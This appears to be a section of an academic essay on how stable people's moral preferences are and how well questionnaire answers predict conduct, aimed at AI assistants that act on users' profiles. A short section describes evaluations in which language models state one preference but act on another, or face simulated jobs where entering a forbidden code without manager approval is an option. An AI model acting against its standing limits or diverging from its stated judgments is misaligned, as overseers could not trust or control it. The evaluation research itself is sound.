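Even a well-designed scenario is a poor record of a person's moral preferences if their answer changes from day to day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the first study (30 people), the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their number of children, how much they used to drink and their criminal record. The second study (82 people) replaced most of these with features such as time on the waiting list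 and how many hours the patient could work after the transplant.

Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up again in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order so that people would be less likely to recognise them. Boerstler and colleagues chose three of these pairs because nearly everyone would agree on them, and the other three because people would disagree. They defined stability as the share of a person's answers to a pair that matched her own more common answer. In the second study, the results were:

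| Repeated pairs | Share choosing the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three uncontroversial pairs | 99.2–99.7% | 99.0–99.6% |
| Three controversial pairs | 52.9–71.9% | 85.8–87.9% |

Across the two studies, people departed from their usual answer to the controversial pairs about 10 to 18 per cent of the time. These rates are more substantial than they may seem, because by definition they cannot exceed 50 per cent. Someone who tossed a coin on each of twenty occasions would depart from their usual answer about 41 per cent of the time on average.

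Few of the changes seem to have been accidental. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice before continuing, and they went back in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. Their choices were less stable when they took longer to answer and when they found the choice hard.

Inconsistency affects a questionnaire that people fill in only once more than the percentages suggest. Someone who gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time will contradict herself about 24 per cent of the time when asked twice. If all thirteen L'Aquila scenarios were this hard for her, a single sitting would have only a 14 per cent chance of recording her usual answer to every one. If she gave her usual answer 99 per cent of the time, the chance would be 88 per cent. The published L'Aquila scenarios probably fall in between, because most of them produced less agreement than the uncontroversial kidney pairs and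 more than the controversial ones.

Repeating the questions would expose the problem, but the 2026 model has no way to handle conflicting answers. Its only firm requirement is that the assistant must follow a stored disposition when it is the only one that matches the situation. If Anna refuses the fruit on Monday and takes it on Friday, and her reasons pass both times, she has two dispositions for the same situation, and the designer has to decide what the assistant does.

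### Noise, reflection and changes of mind

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the kidney study with more people and tried to find out why answers change. The researchers described each patient by eight features and analysed the 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair of patients 6 to 20 per cent of the time. Their answers were most stable when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less stable when the features were evenly divided.

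These figures may be too low. About two thirds of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions. Those who stayed were probably more patient than average, and perhaps more careful.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session, then measured how often the models from different sessions agreed, after correcting for chance agreement. The further apart the sessions were, the less the models agreed. So the weight a person gave to each feature shifted between sessions, as did their individual answers. Models that learned from people's choices made 5 to 16 per cent more errors on participants who were unstable in both ways, and their errors on these participants increased over time.

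People who considered more features gave less stable answers, which is a reason not to treat stability as a sign of moral seriousness. A respondent who always chooses the patient with more years to gain will rarely contradict herself, while one who also considers children, waiting time and the risk of rejection will face many close calls. A project that discarded unstable answers would keep complete profiles mainly for people with simple views.

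Some participants seemed to use fewer features as the sessions went on, while others changed more or less at random. An assistant should ignore a change that comes from tiredness and follow one that comes from reflection. Even the shift to fewer features could come from either, since after a few hundred kidney decisions a person may have worked out what matters to her or may just want to finish. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough to tell such cases apart.

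Asking people for reasons can help, but it may also change the view being recorded. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds about whether a feature of the patients was relevant while reasoning about it. One first said that working hours should not count, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the operation. Others wanted more information and said it might change their judgement. Thinking about consequences did not have this effect in the queue study, perhaps because participants only had to rate them on a scale.

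Moral judgments are also unstable outside kidney cases. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people to judge the same sacrificial dilemmas three times, about a week apart. In these dilemmas, an agent can save several people by sacrificing others. According to Boerstler and colleagues, between 8 and 20 per cent of participants changed their answer about whether the agent should make the sacrifice.

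The views of a group can be steadier than this over longer periods. Bringedal and Isaksson Rø (2024) compared surveys of Norwegian doctors from 2008, 2014 and 2021 in *How stable are moral judgements?* The share who agreed that a patient's lifestyle should count in setting priorities was 17 per cent in 2008 and 14 per cent in 2021. The share who would give smokers lower priority was 42 per cent in 2008 and 44 per cent in 2021. Substantially more doctors agreed with such statements in 2014, when the questionnaire also described particular cases. This may have affected the answers, although something else may have changed that year. A steady percentage also does not show that each doctor kept the same view, since changes in opposite directions cancel out.

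### What people say and what they do

All of these studies compare answers with other answers. The goal of the L'Aquila project is to predict what users would do, so its predictions need to be compared with what users actually do.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) staged a real-life moral dilemma in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. Participants first answered a set of hypothetical trolley-style dilemmas. In the laboratory, some then faced two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The five mice would receive a painful electric shock unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The shock was fake, but the participants did not know that. Others only read about the situation and said what they would do.

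Of the people who faced the real cages, 84 per cent pressed the button, compared with 66 per cent of those who imagined them. People were thus about twice as likely to leave the single mouse alone when the choice was hypothetical. Answers to the trolley-style dilemmas did not predict whether people pressed the button, although they were related to some of what people thought and felt about the decision.

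The gap between 84 and 66 per cent is a problem for predicting what people in general will do, but one could correct for it if everyone shifted in the same direction. A profile is meant to tell one person from another, so it is more serious that individual answers did not predict individual choices. However, those answers were to dilemmas about killing people, and the laboratory choice was about hurting mice. A person's answer to the mouse question might have predicted her behaviour better, but the experiment could not show this because the people who answered that question were not the ones who faced the cages.

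In *What We Say and What We Do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) had participants choose between keeping money for themselves and sparing another person painful electric shocks. Participants were more selfish when the money and the shocks were real than when they only imagined the choice. In a second study, the more detail people had about the hypothetical situation, the closer their answers came to what people did in the real one.

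Real stakes made people readier to harm one mouse for the sake of five in one experiment, and readier to let a stranger suffer for money in the other. A designer therefore can't correct a questionnaire by assuming that people are always kinder, or always stricter, on paper. The effect of added detail is more useful in practice. The L'Aquila scenarios are about three lines long, so they may be the kind of question that predicts conduct worst. A fuller description of the queue, including how long Anna has already waited and what she would miss by moving back, might predict conduct better.

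Neither experiment closely resembles the everyday decisions that the 2026 model is designed for. People rarely have to choose which mouse gets a shock, but they have declined to give money to Wikipedia many times and can remember doing so. Their answers about familiar choices may therefore be more accurate. In the pilot, 78 of 88 respondents said they would not give, which suggests that they were not all trying to look generous.

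If Anna's answers differ from her conduct, it is also unclear which of the two an assistant should follow, since she may want her software to behave better than she does. The questionnaire covers only what she would do, so an answer that doesn't match her conduct could be either a mistaken prediction or a sincere statement of her ideals. A separate question about what she thinks she ought to do would help distinguish the two, but it would make the questionnaire longer.

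### When the agent is a language model

If the assistant runs on a language model, the preference it states may also differ from the one it acts on. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* separates three questions that researchers might ask a model about the same dilemma, whether to report somebody. They can ask for its moral judgement ("Is it right to report?"), its prediction of what people would do, or its own decision ("Do you report?").

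Comparing the replies can reveal a model that rates reporting as right but answers that it does not report, or one that predicts people will behave worse than the standard it gives. The answer to "Do you report?" is still only a statement, so it corresponds to the responses of participants who read about the mice rather than the actions of those who stood in front of the cages.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) comes closer to testing conduct by placing models in simulated jobs, where they make each choice through a tool call, a command to a connected program. The model has to decide under time pressure, and waiting for a human also has consequences. In one scenario, an engineer dealing with a chemical spill asks the model to enter an intervention code, which its standing instructions forbid without a manager's approval. In another, the model has to decide whether to recommend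 a sale. In a third, a prospective customer of a financial service asks about its data policies, and the model may disclose a specific detail but has been discouraged from doing so unless necessary.

Both courses of action are morally defensible in the basic version of each scenario, so a model isn't penalized for choosing either. The researchers assess whether it chooses consistently and coherently. They assess correctness only where the facts settle the matter, for example when the customer cites the law that authorizes the disclosure. The paper argues that language-model agents lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment, so consistency comes before the question of whose values a model should follow.

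This method of scoring would suit personal assistants, because soft ethics also allows more than one defensible choice. Researchers could combine it with the questions about reporting. They would ask a model whether it is right to disclose the detail and whether the model would do so, then put the model in the simulated job and record its tool call. For Anna's assistant, they would add her profile to the instructions and compare the tool call with what the profile recommends. This would distinguish a profile that misdescribes Anna from a model that does not follow it, two errors that look the same from outside.

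### A test for the 2026 model

A study of the 2026 model could use a larger set of scenarios, say forty, that divide people more evenly than the fruit example does. The researchers would build each person's profile from thirty scenarios and hold back the other ten. Before looking at the data, they would also have to choose one rule for applying recorded dispositions to new situations, since Donati and colleagues leave that choice open. If they tried enough rules afterwards, one would probably fit the data by chance.

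Some of the held-back scenarios should be small variations on those in the profile. Donati and colleagues suggest one in which ripe fruit also lies on the ground, going to waste. They expect some people to switch from refusing to taking the fruit, and those who would have taken it anyway to have stronger reasons. If many people switched the other way, or if the profile could not be used to identify those who switched, the stored ratings would be missing something important about why people refuse.

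Other held-back scenarios should cover different matters, such as privacy or money, because the model is supposed to generalize beyond parks and post offices. The two kinds need separate scores, because a high average could otherwise come entirely from the near copies.

Every participant should answer at least some scenarios again a week or two later. This sets a realistic upper limit on accuracy, since no profile can reliably predict answers that the person gives inconsistently. The kidney figures indicate how much a profile might improve on simply predicting the majority's answer. On the controversial pairs, always naming the more popular patient would be right 53 to 72 per cent of the time. If a person gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time, a single earlier answer to the same pair would match her next one about 76 per cent of the time. A profile that beat the majority's answer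 on such pairs would capture something about her in particular, but on the uncontroversial pairs it could add almost nothing.

The researchers could use the same data to test the similarity filter. They would record every choice, including those whose reasons fail the filter, and check whether the choices that pass predict later answers better than those that fail. If both predict equally well, the program is discarding useful information.

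Observing behaviour is harder, but it is feasible because the model covers small, everyday choices. Participants could install an assistant that joins real electronic queues and calculates whether to swap, but leaves the decision to its user. It should not show her its recommendation before she decides, because she might simply accept it. Researchers could also pay participants for their time and then let them donate part of the money. In both cases, researchers could compare what a person's profile recommends, what she said in the questionnaire and what she did.

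The researchers must also decide in advance which circumstances count as interference, so that they cannot explain away every selfish act afterwards. They could ask about tiredness, time pressure and stress before each choice, and exclude only the cases that reach a limit they have already set.

The study would have to be much larger than the pilot. Only 12 of the 88 respondents would have taken the fruit, and only 10 would have given money to Wikipedia. At those rates, finding 100 people who would take the fruit requires about 730 respondents, and finding 100 who would donate requires 880.
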